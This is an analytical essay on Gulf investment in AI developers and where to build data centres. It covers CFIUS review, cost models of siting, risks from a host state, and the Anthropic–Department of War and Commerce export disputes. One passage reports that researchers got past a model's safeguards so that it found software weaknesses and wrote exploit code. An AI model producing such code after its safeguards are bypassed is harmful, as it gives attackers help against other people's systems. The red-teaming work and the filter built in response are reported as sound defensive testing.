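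- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a board seat, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to one; or
- a part in important decisions about the technology or data, beyond voting its shares.

A 1% stake with an observer's seat could therefore need more scrutiny than a 5% stake without one. Filing is often voluntary, but a state-backed investor must notify the committee if a foreign government owns at least 49% of it and it acquires at least 25% of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses. MGX has far less than 25% of the votes in Anthropic.

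The rules cover the formal channels of influence well, including control, board seats and secret technical information, although the law excludes ordinary financial information about a company's performance. They mostly do not cover informal channels. CFIUS cannot review a developer's hope of future investment, and a contract to supply ADNOC with AI is not an investment in OpenAI. The committee also does not consider whether an investor's government jails its critics, unless that affects American security.

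Cerebras had to delay its plans to go public while CFIUS examined G42's investment, and it agreed to give G42 non-voting shares. The committee cleared the deal in March 2025. Because G42's stake was small, making its shares non-voting took away little power, and it did not reduce Cerebras's reliance on G42 as its largest customer.

CFIUS keeps its files confidential, so outsiders generally cannot tell whether it reviewed an investment unless the companies disclose the review. A fund's presence on a list of investors does not prove that the committee approved the investment, because many small, passive stakes never need approval.

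### How sovereign wealth funds behave as shareholders

Economists have tried to measure the influence of sovereign wealth funds by looking at what happens to companies after the funds buy shares. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), by Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson, compares about 1,000 share purchases that these funds made in listed companies between 1980 and 2012 with almost 6,000 by private financial investors.

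The economists first measured how much each company's share price moved relative to the market when the purchase became public. Prices rose after both kinds of purchase, but less when the buyer was a sovereign wealth fund. The companies these funds bought into also had weaker sales growth and lower returns on assets over the next three years. These gaps remained when the economists allowed for differences between the companies and the deals, and for the possibility that the funds chose worse companies.

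The discount was larger when a fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a larger stake. The economists concluded that political influence reduces a company's value. MGX resembles the government-controlled funds in that its chairman is a serving national security adviser. But it has a small stake in Anthropic and no known board seat, so the study gives little reason to expect a large effect on the company.

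Other studies disagree about how active these funds are. In a 2010 study of 227 purchases and 47 sales, Kathryn Dewenter, Xi Han and Paul Malatesta found that slightly more than half of the companies later had at least one event that suggested the fund was monitoring or influencing them. In a 2011 study of about 400 investments, Jason Kotter and Ugur Lel found that the funds behaved much like other passive institutions, with little lasting effect on performance or governance. The findings may differ partly because Dewenter and her colleagues counted events such as business deals connected to the fund or its government as signs of influence.

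Who runs a fund also seems to affect how it invests. Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar studied 2,662 private equity investments by 29 funds between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians involved in their management were more likely to invest at home, and the industries they chose there tended to lose value afterwards. Funds that relied on outside managers did better. This is evidence that political leaders use funds for political ends, though mainly in their own economies.

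These studies all have the same weakness when applied to AI. They detect influence mostly through its effect on companies' value, but a government could gain something important from a developer without lowering the developer's value much. A developer's profits might even rise if it kept quiet about political prisoners or failed to investigate a security agency's use of its model. The companies studied were also mostly banks, property firms and manufacturers, which had much less to offer a government that wanted to watch its people.

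### Observations that would reveal influence

Outsiders would learn more from particular decisions than from the size of a stake. The clearest evidence would be a document in which a fund asks for something and the developer agrees, such as a side letter or a leaked message like Amodei's. Several other observations would also count:

- The developer changes its rules on surveillance or data centres shortly before a Gulf fund invests, while rivals without Gulf money keep theirs.
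- It cuts off an ordinary customer for a use that it allows at G42 or a state agency.
- A state-owned buyer pays much less than a private company of the same size, or gets a new model earlier.
- Its staff publish criticism of repression in China and Russia, but managers remove similar passages about the UAE.
- A fund drops out of a round soon after the developer refuses one of its requests.

The last of these would show that a fund had tried and failed to use its money as leverage. A developer that wanted to prove its independence could publish the requests it receives from state-backed shareholders and its responses, as many technology companies already do with government requests for user data.

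Anthropic's record so far offers some evidence on both sides. Its May 2026 paper on authoritarian AI never mentions Abu Dhabi's stake, as one would expect if the company did not want to offend an investor. But the company's focus on China is older than MGX's investment, and it had other obvious reasons not to advertise the stake. In January 2026, four months after Qatar's fund first invested, Amodei published his warning about building very large data centres where the rule of law is weaker. MGX and the Qatari fund both invested the following month, so it seems that neither made silence on that subject a condition of its money.

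## What it costs to avoid an authoritarian host state and what it risks to accept one

Unlike a small shareholder, who cannot give a developer orders, a host state can send police into a data centre. A company can avoid this danger only by building elsewhere, which may lose it money. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, provides figures for estimating how much.

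### The Carnegie model

The model compares the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UAE is the only one whose people cannot vote their government out.

For each country, the researchers add up twelve years of revenue and subtract the costs of construction, chips, power, staff and taxes. They then add the business's estimated value at the end of that period, which they set at eight times its average yearly earnings. They discount future money by about 6% a year after inflation. They assume that each Nvidia GB200 chip initially rents for $10 an hour, that customers use the chips 70% of the time, and that the owner replaces them every four years. Revenue is the same in every country.

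Computing equipment makes up about 80% of the upfront cost and costs about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference. Speed matters most. The average time from approval to first operation is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. For an American data centre worth about $10 billion over its lifetime, each year of delay costs about $550 million, compared with $441 million for a doubling of the electricity price and $338 million for the loss of the usual state tax breaks.

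Discounting explains most of the cost of delay. At a 6% discount rate, a $10 billion project that starts a year late, with nothing else changed, loses about $570 million in value, close to the model's figure of $550 million. The researchers also argue that a developer with earlier access to chips can build better models and win more customers. The $550 million does not seem to include this benefit, so a delay may cost an AI developer more than it costs a company that only rents out chips.

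### The price of choosing a democracy

In the model, a data centre in the UAE is worth about 3.5% more than the same one in the United States, before allowing for war. On a $10 billion project, a company that chose the United States on principle would give up about $350 million. It could make that up with about 2% more revenue, since a 5% rise in revenue raises the data centre's modelled value by 8.5%.

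Speed accounts for less than a third of the $350 million, because two months of delay cost about $100 million. The rest presumably comes from differences in tax and other costs.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran attacked the UAE in response. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore added two war scenarios, and the United States comes out ahead in both.

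| Scenario | What changes in the UAE | UAE compared with the US | Effect of choosing the US on a $10 billion project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | Nothing | 3.5% ahead | Loses $350 million |
| Short war | Six months' delay, non-computing construction costs up 10%, war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year | 1.7% behind | Gains $170 million |
| Long war | A year's delay, the same costs up 20%, insurance at 1% | 7.8% behind | Gains $780 million |

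On these figures, the United States becomes the better choice on financial grounds alone when the chance of the long war exceeds about 31%, assuming the only alternative is peace. The two countries are equally good when 3.5 × (1 − *q*) = 7.8 × *q*, where *q* is the chance of the long war. If the only alternative to peace is the short war, the threshold is about 67%.

The war scenarios may underestimate costs in the UAE. The researchers cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. That 5% rate is five times the one in their long-war scenario, though prices that high may not last.

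Choosing a slow democracy costs far more. A German data centre would open 20 months after an Emirati one. If each year of delay costs 5.5% of the project's value in Germany too, the wait alone would cost about $900 million. The wait would cost about $825 million in South Korea and $550 million in the United Kingdom. Which democracy a company chooses therefore affects its profits more than whether it avoids the UAE.

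A company can also turn to other democracies if the United States slows down. With an extra year's delay, the United States would fall to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. In the model, it overtakes the UAE if its typical project time falls by nine months, to about fifteen. Some American sites are already much faster than average. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, in thirteen months, and Amazon and Anthropic had nearly 500 megawatts running in Indiana within eighteen. But a company that can find the best site in Texas can probably also find a better than average one in Abu Dhabi.

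### Applying the figures to training clusters

These estimates are rough even for the kind of data centre they describe. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their build times outside the United States, because they found few comparable projects. A gap of two months between the UAE and the United States could easily be wrong. The build times also exclude finding land and getting planning permission, when local opponents may cause the most trouble.

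The figures are even less reliable for training clusters. A 100-megawatt site is now too small to train the most advanced AI models, and the cluster that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi is meant to be ten times larger. The model also bases a data centre's value on the rent its chips could earn. But developers build training clusters mainly to finish better models before their rivals, so saving a few months could be worth much more than discounting implies.

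The UAE might also have an advantage for larger sites. The American average of 24 months combines about 18 months for projects that generate their own power at first, usually from gas, and 30 for those that wait for the grid. On-site power works well for a few hundred megawatts but is difficult for several gigawatts. If a big American cluster had to wait for the grid, the extra six months would add almost 3% to the cost of choosing the United States.

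The UAE's electricity supply is also limited. The full five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. Their advantage in speed could disappear after the first few large sites.

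### Why the UAE is fast and Americans object

Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI data centres first. An American developer may have to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments, any of which can slow a project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that Gulf governments can override political opposition.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data centre in March 2026, and 48% were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Half of those against data centres mentioned the centres' use of resources, such as water and energy, while most supporters mentioned jobs.

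Opposition to local data centres has also grown quickly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) puts it at 49% in February and March and 61% in June and July. The first figure is much lower than Gallup's from around the same time, probably because Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre. A YouGov survey the previous November had found 40% in favour and 32% against, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026).

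The share of Annenberg's respondents who expected AI to harm the country stayed at about 40% over those four months. Heavy users of AI were more hopeful about its effects than people who never used it, but 60% of the heavy users still opposed a data centre nearby.

Politicians have responded by restricting new data centres. In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas wanted his state to be an "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026, three months before he was up for re-election, he stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's grid until officials had audited them. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that he extended the pause to environmental permits in September. Loudoun County in Virginia voted to pause new data centre applications the same month.

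The Texas pause was limited. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*, cites two campaign groups that counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium. Regulators were reviewing permits again by 18 November, according to Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, which calls Abbott the "outgoing" governor. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of projects and cost them up to $15 billion. That is up to about $30 million per 100 megawatts, far less than the $178 million that three months of delay costs in the Carnegie model, though the two estimates may include different costs.

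### Whether a democrat may use speed gained without asking residents

AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* describes American developers struggling to secure "popular consent" for data centres, while Saudi Arabia and the UAE try to attract the projects that Americans turn away. Consent to a data centre is a smaller matter than consent to a government, but residents who cannot safely oppose their government may not be able to refuse a data centre either.

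Someone who believes in democracy could say that a company should not profit from people's inability to refuse a data centre. Suppose people in a Texas county vote against one because of its noise and demand for water, and the company then builds it where neighbours with the same complaints cannot stop it. The vote would only have moved the burden to people who had no say. The company would save money the way a manufacturer does by moving its factory to a country where strikes are illegal. This is especially awkward for a company that says democracies should set the terms for AI, since it would be going abroad to escape terms that a democracy had set.

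Moving the data centre abroad may also frustrate Americans who do not live near it. In the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. American officials would find it harder to inspect the data centre there, so a company that left to satisfy its neighbours could make it harder for that majority to get the regulation it wants.

The other answer is that people who reject a local data centre have not voted against building one elsewhere, since most of the reasons they give concern their own area. The Abu Dhabi campus is in a desert and may bother few people, and many Emiratis may be proud of it. Most American delays come from waits for grid connections and shortages of equipment, which have little to do with voting. An objector with a good lawyer can also sometimes hold up a project that most residents want. Supporters of democracy have no reason to value these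 delays for their own sake.

Democracies can also move quickly. Texas officials gave the Abilene site its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks, and Finland reviews different permits at the same time. The French state owns the country's main electricity company, and it has chosen sites for data centres and dealt with the land permits in advance. A democrat can accept any time the UAE saves in these ways, because the objection applies only to time saved by silencing people.

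A company would struggle to tell these savings apart in Abu Dhabi, where silence is weak evidence that people agree. A developer could offer to pay for an independent survey of people living near the site and publish the results, but it could not guarantee the safety of anyone who organised against the site.

### What a host state could do

*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the American think tank Brookings, sets out the main risks of building abroad. It describes them as risks to the United States, but most are also risks to the developer or its users. The paper is the first in a series that Google's charitable arm helps to fund.

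Every host government, including that of the United States, has some legal power to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. In the UAE, however, a company ordered to hand over a dissident's chatbot conversations could not appeal to an independent court. The Gulf states have proposed "digital embassies", which CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes as data centres where foreign governments and firms keep their data under their own countries' laws. This might reassure a company in ordinary times, but the protection depends on the host keeping its promise when it most wants the data.

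Someone could also steal the models. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. The thief might be a foreign spy, an employee or the host state itself. In late 2024 Yusuf Mahmood, a researcher at RAND, told the AI publication Transformer that weights would be "significantly harder" to secure abroad. Konstantin Pilz, another researcher, added that American intelligence agencies would be less able to investigate or prevent theft there. Brookings also warns of sabotage and of secret access that would let someone tamper with a model.

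A third risk is that the host gains leverage as the developer invests more. Before construction starts, a developer that dislikes the host's terms can go elsewhere at little cost. Once the site is running, leaving means abandoning the building, perhaps losing the chips, and waiting about two years for a replacement in the United States. In the Carnegie model, a new 100-megawatt site brings in nearly $200 million a month, so the developer could lose up to $4.8 billion in revenue over those two years. Renting chips elsewhere could reduce that loss, but the host could still ask for favours worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the developer might find it cheaper to agree than to leave.

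A host government would also lose by seizing a data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a model running there soon falls behind if its developer stops updating it. The government would be left with ageing chips and an ageing model, and other companies would be slower to build in the country. The prospect of these losses would do more to deter a ruler who plans for the long term than one in a war or a coup, who may care more about the next few weeks than about foreign investment.

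### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

Physical attack, the last risk Brookings lists, had already happened. At the start of March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

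Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked by Iran.

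A data centre is large and hard to hide, and an attacker can stop it working by damaging the cooling system, transformers or generators, without destroying the chips. Builders can use stronger concrete, dig underground or install air defences, but Brookings doubts that these would reliably stop repeated attacks by swarms of cheap drones.

### Separating the government from the location

These risks have different causes. One way to separate them is to ask whether each would remain if the UAE had a different government, and then whether it would remain if the UAE had the same government but was somewhere else. The answers in the table are judgements.

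| Risk | If the UAE became a democracy | If the same government ruled a safer place |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to disclose data | Independent courts could refuse some of them | Unchanged |
| Theft of models by the host | Less likely, since courts and voters could punish it | Unchanged |
| Theft by another country's spies | Little change | Little change |
| Leverage from sunk investment | Remains, though voters and courts could check the government | Unchanged |
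| Use of the computing to watch critics | Much less likely | Unchanged |
| Drone and missile attack | Unchanged while the country hosts American forces | Much less likely |
| Damage to undersea cables | Unchanged | Less likely |

The last two risks come from the UAE's location and its allies. In 2024, cuts to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Democracies can face similar dangers. Brookings compares overseas data centres with the chip factories in Taiwan, a democracy that China threatens to take by force.

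The Iranian strikes are therefore a poor argument against dealing with authoritarian governments. They reduce what a company gives up by avoiding the UAE, but they are not evidence of how its rulers would treat a developer or its users. Air defences and bunkers also would not protect a developer from the Emirati police.

The risks that do come from authoritarian rule are harder to express in money. The Carnegie model covers the costs of delay and insurance, but a company's insurance cannot protect dissidents from arrest. Abu Dhabi's Falcon Eye surveillance system already uses AI to analyse images from thousands of cameras. CSIS warns that such systems could further restrict political speech in states that punish dissent severely. Company accounts don't record harm to the people affected, so a profit-and-loss calculation leaves out much of what critics of these deals object to.

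### The state of the Gulf projects

OpenAI and its partners are still building in Abu Dhabi, although the plans have changed. Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the five-gigawatt campus, should cost about $30 billion. In September, Reuters' sources expected it to go ahead with extra protection from air attack. They thought the other four gigawatts would probably be spread across the country rather than built on one site, with some buildings possibly underground or inside mountains. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress".

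In mid-November, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (IT Business Net, 2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year". Neither OpenAI nor G42 appears to have announced by early December that this capacity was running.

Saudi Arabia plans to build more but has built less. HUMAIN has picked a contractor to prepare the site for a six-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that construction has begun on the first 100 megawatts of another campus, on the Red Sea coast. 东方财富网's *沙特主权财富基金PIF旗下Humain启动百兆瓦级数据中心建设* (2026) reports an expected opening in 2028. That would be 16 to 28 months after work began, so building in Saudi Arabia, which the Carnegie model does not cover, may be no faster than in the United States.

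HUMAIN's borrowing also suggests that most of the computing is some way off. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes two loans that HUMAIN agreed in November with a Saudi state fund. The first provides up to $373 million for power connections that could support a gigawatt of computing. The second provides up to $293 million for chips, but only enough for about 25 megawatts, or 2.5% of that capacity. The kingdom seems to be betting that developers will go wherever electricity is ready.

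### Training models and serving users

A developer can decide separately where to train its models and where to run them for users. The case for training in the Gulf is weak. A training cluster can be almost anywhere with enough power, so a developer can choose the site in a democracy where it can build fastest. The cluster also holds the developer's newest models and research, which are what a spy would find most valuable to steal. A successful attack on it could delay the next model for every user, even if the developer kept copies of its work elsewhere.

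The usual argument for serving users from data centres in the Gulf is that people nearby get answers sooner. Brookings thinks this matters, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the delay from a more distant data centre is insignificant for most uses of AI today. A person in Dubai would hardly notice if a chatbot ran in Finland. Distance will matter more for self-driving cars and live translation. Some countries also require companies to keep certain data within their borders, so a developer that wants customers there may have to use a local data centre.

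A data centre that serves users is less valuable to a spy than a training cluster, but more useful to a government that wants to know what people are saying, because it handles their questions and documents. An order to disclose its data could therefore affect far more people. Such a data centre can also serve the state. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has described Stargate UAE as large enough to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. Reuters' sources said officials were considering putting the computers that hold military data inside mountains.

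A company worried about theft and its own independence should therefore be most reluctant to train models in the Gulf. If its concern is Emirati dissidents, it should examine more closely the data centres that serve users and who those users are.

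## Whether the developers' own government can settle the question

A developer could leave these judgements about dissidents and data centres to the US government. The best argument for doing so rests more on equality than on expertise. The philosopher Thomas Christiano points out that citizens disagree about what is right, and that each is biased towards their own interests and background. A democratic vote gives everyone's judgement equal weight. Someone who ignores the result because they think they know better treats their own judgement as worth more than other people's. On this view, an elected government, unlike a company, has a right to decide, even if the company would decide better.

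Christiano's argument is about laws. Applied to a company, it might support any of three claims:

- The company must obey lawful orders.
- It must sell the government what the government wants to buy.
- It should trust the government's judgement of foreign partners.

The argument supports the first claim well, though Christiano thinks democratic authority ends when a majority takes away other citizens' votes or basic liberties. The argument supports the second claim only where legislators have compelled a sale. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise some defence contracts. Where no such law applies, a company can decline to sell without overruling anyone's vote.

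The third claim is about evidence. A duty to obey does not include a duty to agree, since an outvoted citizen can pay a tax and still think it foolish. American approval of Gulf deals also does not oblige anyone to make them.

### The dispute with the Department of War

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable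 enough for such warfare, and it argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

The department replied that the law already limits what the military may do, and that elected officials should set any further limits. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a practical version of this argument, saying that a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates a risk in wartime even if it does not intend sabotage.

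Officials also had specific complaints. Emil Michael, an under secretary, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei publicly accepted that the department "makes military decisions", but said Anthropic could not in good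 conscience accept the terms.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces.

OpenAI reached its own deal with the department within hours. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the phrase "any lawful use" and said the contract made clear that domestic surveillance was unlawful. OpenAI later admitted the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and negotiated further limits on intelligence agencies' use of its models.

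### What the courts decided

The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. Four weeks later, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled two to one for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law on supply chain risk | A defence procurement law about sabotage by "an adversary" | A 2018 law about sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" |
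| Was Anthropic a risk? | No. It cannot reach, change or shut down a model after the department has deployed it | Yes. Restrictions built into Claude had blocked some government tasks, and officials could not be sure it would work as needed |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No. The department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Result | The judge permanently barred the measures before her | The department may keep Claude out of its systems |

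Both courts accepted that the department can choose another supplier, but they disagreed about why it acted. Lin thought the security reasons were a pretext, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model. The D.C. Circuit's majority gave more weight to a military planner's need to know what a model will refuse to do.

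Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the department's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, also objected to the ruling, warning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply chain risk.

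On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises its argument that American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands if the ruling stands. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He noted that the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

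### Refusing to sell and selling with conditions

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. But three days earlier he had told the company that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. If that was true, Anthropic's refusal could not block any military operation. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The accusation would be much stronger against a company with no competitors, or against several companies that all insisted on the same terms.

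The department had a better argument about conditions. A company that sells with conditions keeps some say over what the buyer does later, perhaps in the middle of a war, whereas a buyer who is refused can go elsewhere. This was a good reason to replace Anthropic, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change, but it did not justify ordering private companies to stop trading with Anthropic on work unrelated to defence. Lin found that no law gave Hegseth the power to do that.

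The dispute also shows that deferring to "the government" can be hard when parts of it disagree. The president and the secretary of war wanted no further dealings with Anthropic, while other officials were discussing how to use its newest model. Judges, who decide what the elected branches may lawfully do, disagreed with one another. Anthropic could fairly say that its lawsuit used the government's own procedures.

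### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

Three months later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

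The two models are the same underlying system, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around some of those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found they could do the same. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model that writes secure code.

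The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as the first time the department had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

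Anthropic complied, although it called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also promises the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard.

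Anthropic acted consistently in the two disputes. It obeyed an order it thought mistaken and refused to sign a contract that no law required it to sign, and neither decision involved trusting officials' judgement.

The order also matters when choosing a host state. A developer that avoids Abu Dhabi because its rulers might seize a data centre still depends on a government that can make it withdraw its best product within hours. The main difference is that people can contest the order afterwards. Anthropic criticised it publicly the same day, and a customer could challenge it before an independent judge.

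### Emirati money and the president's family company

A company that defers to Washington on the Gulf needs reason to think officials judged the Gulf on its merits. Reports in early 2026 gave grounds for doubt. Representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and G42, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Eric Trump signed the deal four days before his father's inauguration in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026).

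The Wall Street Journal reported that $187 million went to Trump family entities and $31 million to relatives of Steve Witkoff, who became the president's envoy. According to Polskie Radio's account of the report, Sheikh Tahnoon met Trump and Witkoff several times over the following months and expressed interest in working together on AI. In May the administration agreed to let the UAE buy the advanced chips Tahnoon had long wanted. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior G42 executive was also an adviser to World Liberty.

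Everyone involved on the American side denies a connection. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. A White House spokeswoman said his assets are in a trust managed by his children and "there are no conflicts of interest". World Liberty called any link with the chip decision "100% false". Its spokesman said neither Trump nor Witkoff had any part in the deal, according to The Jerusalem Post.

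Nobody has shown that the money led the administration to approve the chips. The administration had other reasons, including rivalry with China and the UAE's promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. But a company deciding how far to trust an approval does not need proof of a bribe. Judges step aside from cases involving companies whose shares they own, even if they would have ruled fairly, because nobody else can check whether they would have.

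A conflict of interest makes government approval weaker evidence that a deal is good for the public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company thinks a deal is equally likely to be good or bad for the public, and that careful officials approve 90% of good deals and 30% of bad ones. Their approval raises the chance that the deal is good from 50% to 75%. If a private interest led them to approve 60% of bad deals, their approval would raise it only to 60%. Approval is weaker evidence whenever officials might have been influenced, even if they weren't.

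The government still has the right to give orders despite the conflict of interest, since courts do not usually strike down a law because an official gained from it. But the conflict weakens the argument that voters can hold officials to account, because the public did not learn who had bought the stake until about a year later.

Developers are in an awkward position to complain, because anyone who says that MGX's shares give Sheikh Tahnoon no influence over a developer has to explain why his stake in World Liberty is worrying. Two good answers are that his World Liberty stake was far larger than the roughly 2% of Anthropic that MGX probably owns, and that Anthropic named MGX as an investor at the time. But these are differences of degree and disclosure, and developers could improve their disclosure.

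### People who are affected and have no vote

Even an elected government without conflicts of interest answers only to its own voters. Emiratis have no say in American decisions to export chips, even if their own police use those chips to track them down. The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This principle explains why people resent smoke from a factory across the border, and on its face it means that Americans alone should not decide who gets the most powerful AI.

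The main objection to giving everyone affected by a decision a say in it is that nearly everyone would have a say in nearly everything. Robert Nozick imagined four men who all propose to the same woman. Her choice deeply affects each of them, but none is entitled to a vote on it. The principle can also be circular, since nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until they know what was decided. Robert Goodin accepts that the principle might give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost any question.

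Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose a more workable version, in which people's power over a decision is proportional to their stake in it. An Emirati dissident would then have a far stronger claim to a say than an American who might pay slightly less for electricity. Others would give a say only to people whom a government commands. That would exclude most foreigners, but they would still have a complaint if the decision harmed them.

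Anthropic's restrictions protected Americans more than foreigners. It refused to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. One reason to treat Americans differently is that a government that spies on its own voters can weaken their control over it. But a foreigner under mass surveillance may lose just as much privacy, and cannot vote against the officials responsible.

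American approval can settle whether a company breaks American law, but the US government has no authority to accept a risk on behalf of someone in Abu Dhabi, so its approval doesn't settle that person's complaint. The company has no such authority either, but it can at least consider the harm to that person when it decides whether to sell.

### The legitimacy of companies' own power

Hegseth was right that nobody elected Anthropic's executives. The company would do badly on most of the tests of legitimacy that philosophers apply to governments. Even its ordinary shareholders have little say in how it is run, and the hundreds of millions of people who use its models have no say in what those models refuse to do. On Pettit's account of domination, the good intentions of the people in charge would not help.

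Companies usually answer that they govern only themselves and that their customers can leave. This is a good answer as long as customers have somewhere else to go. If people came to depend on two or three developers for medicine, work and defence, a developer's terms of use would start to resemble laws.

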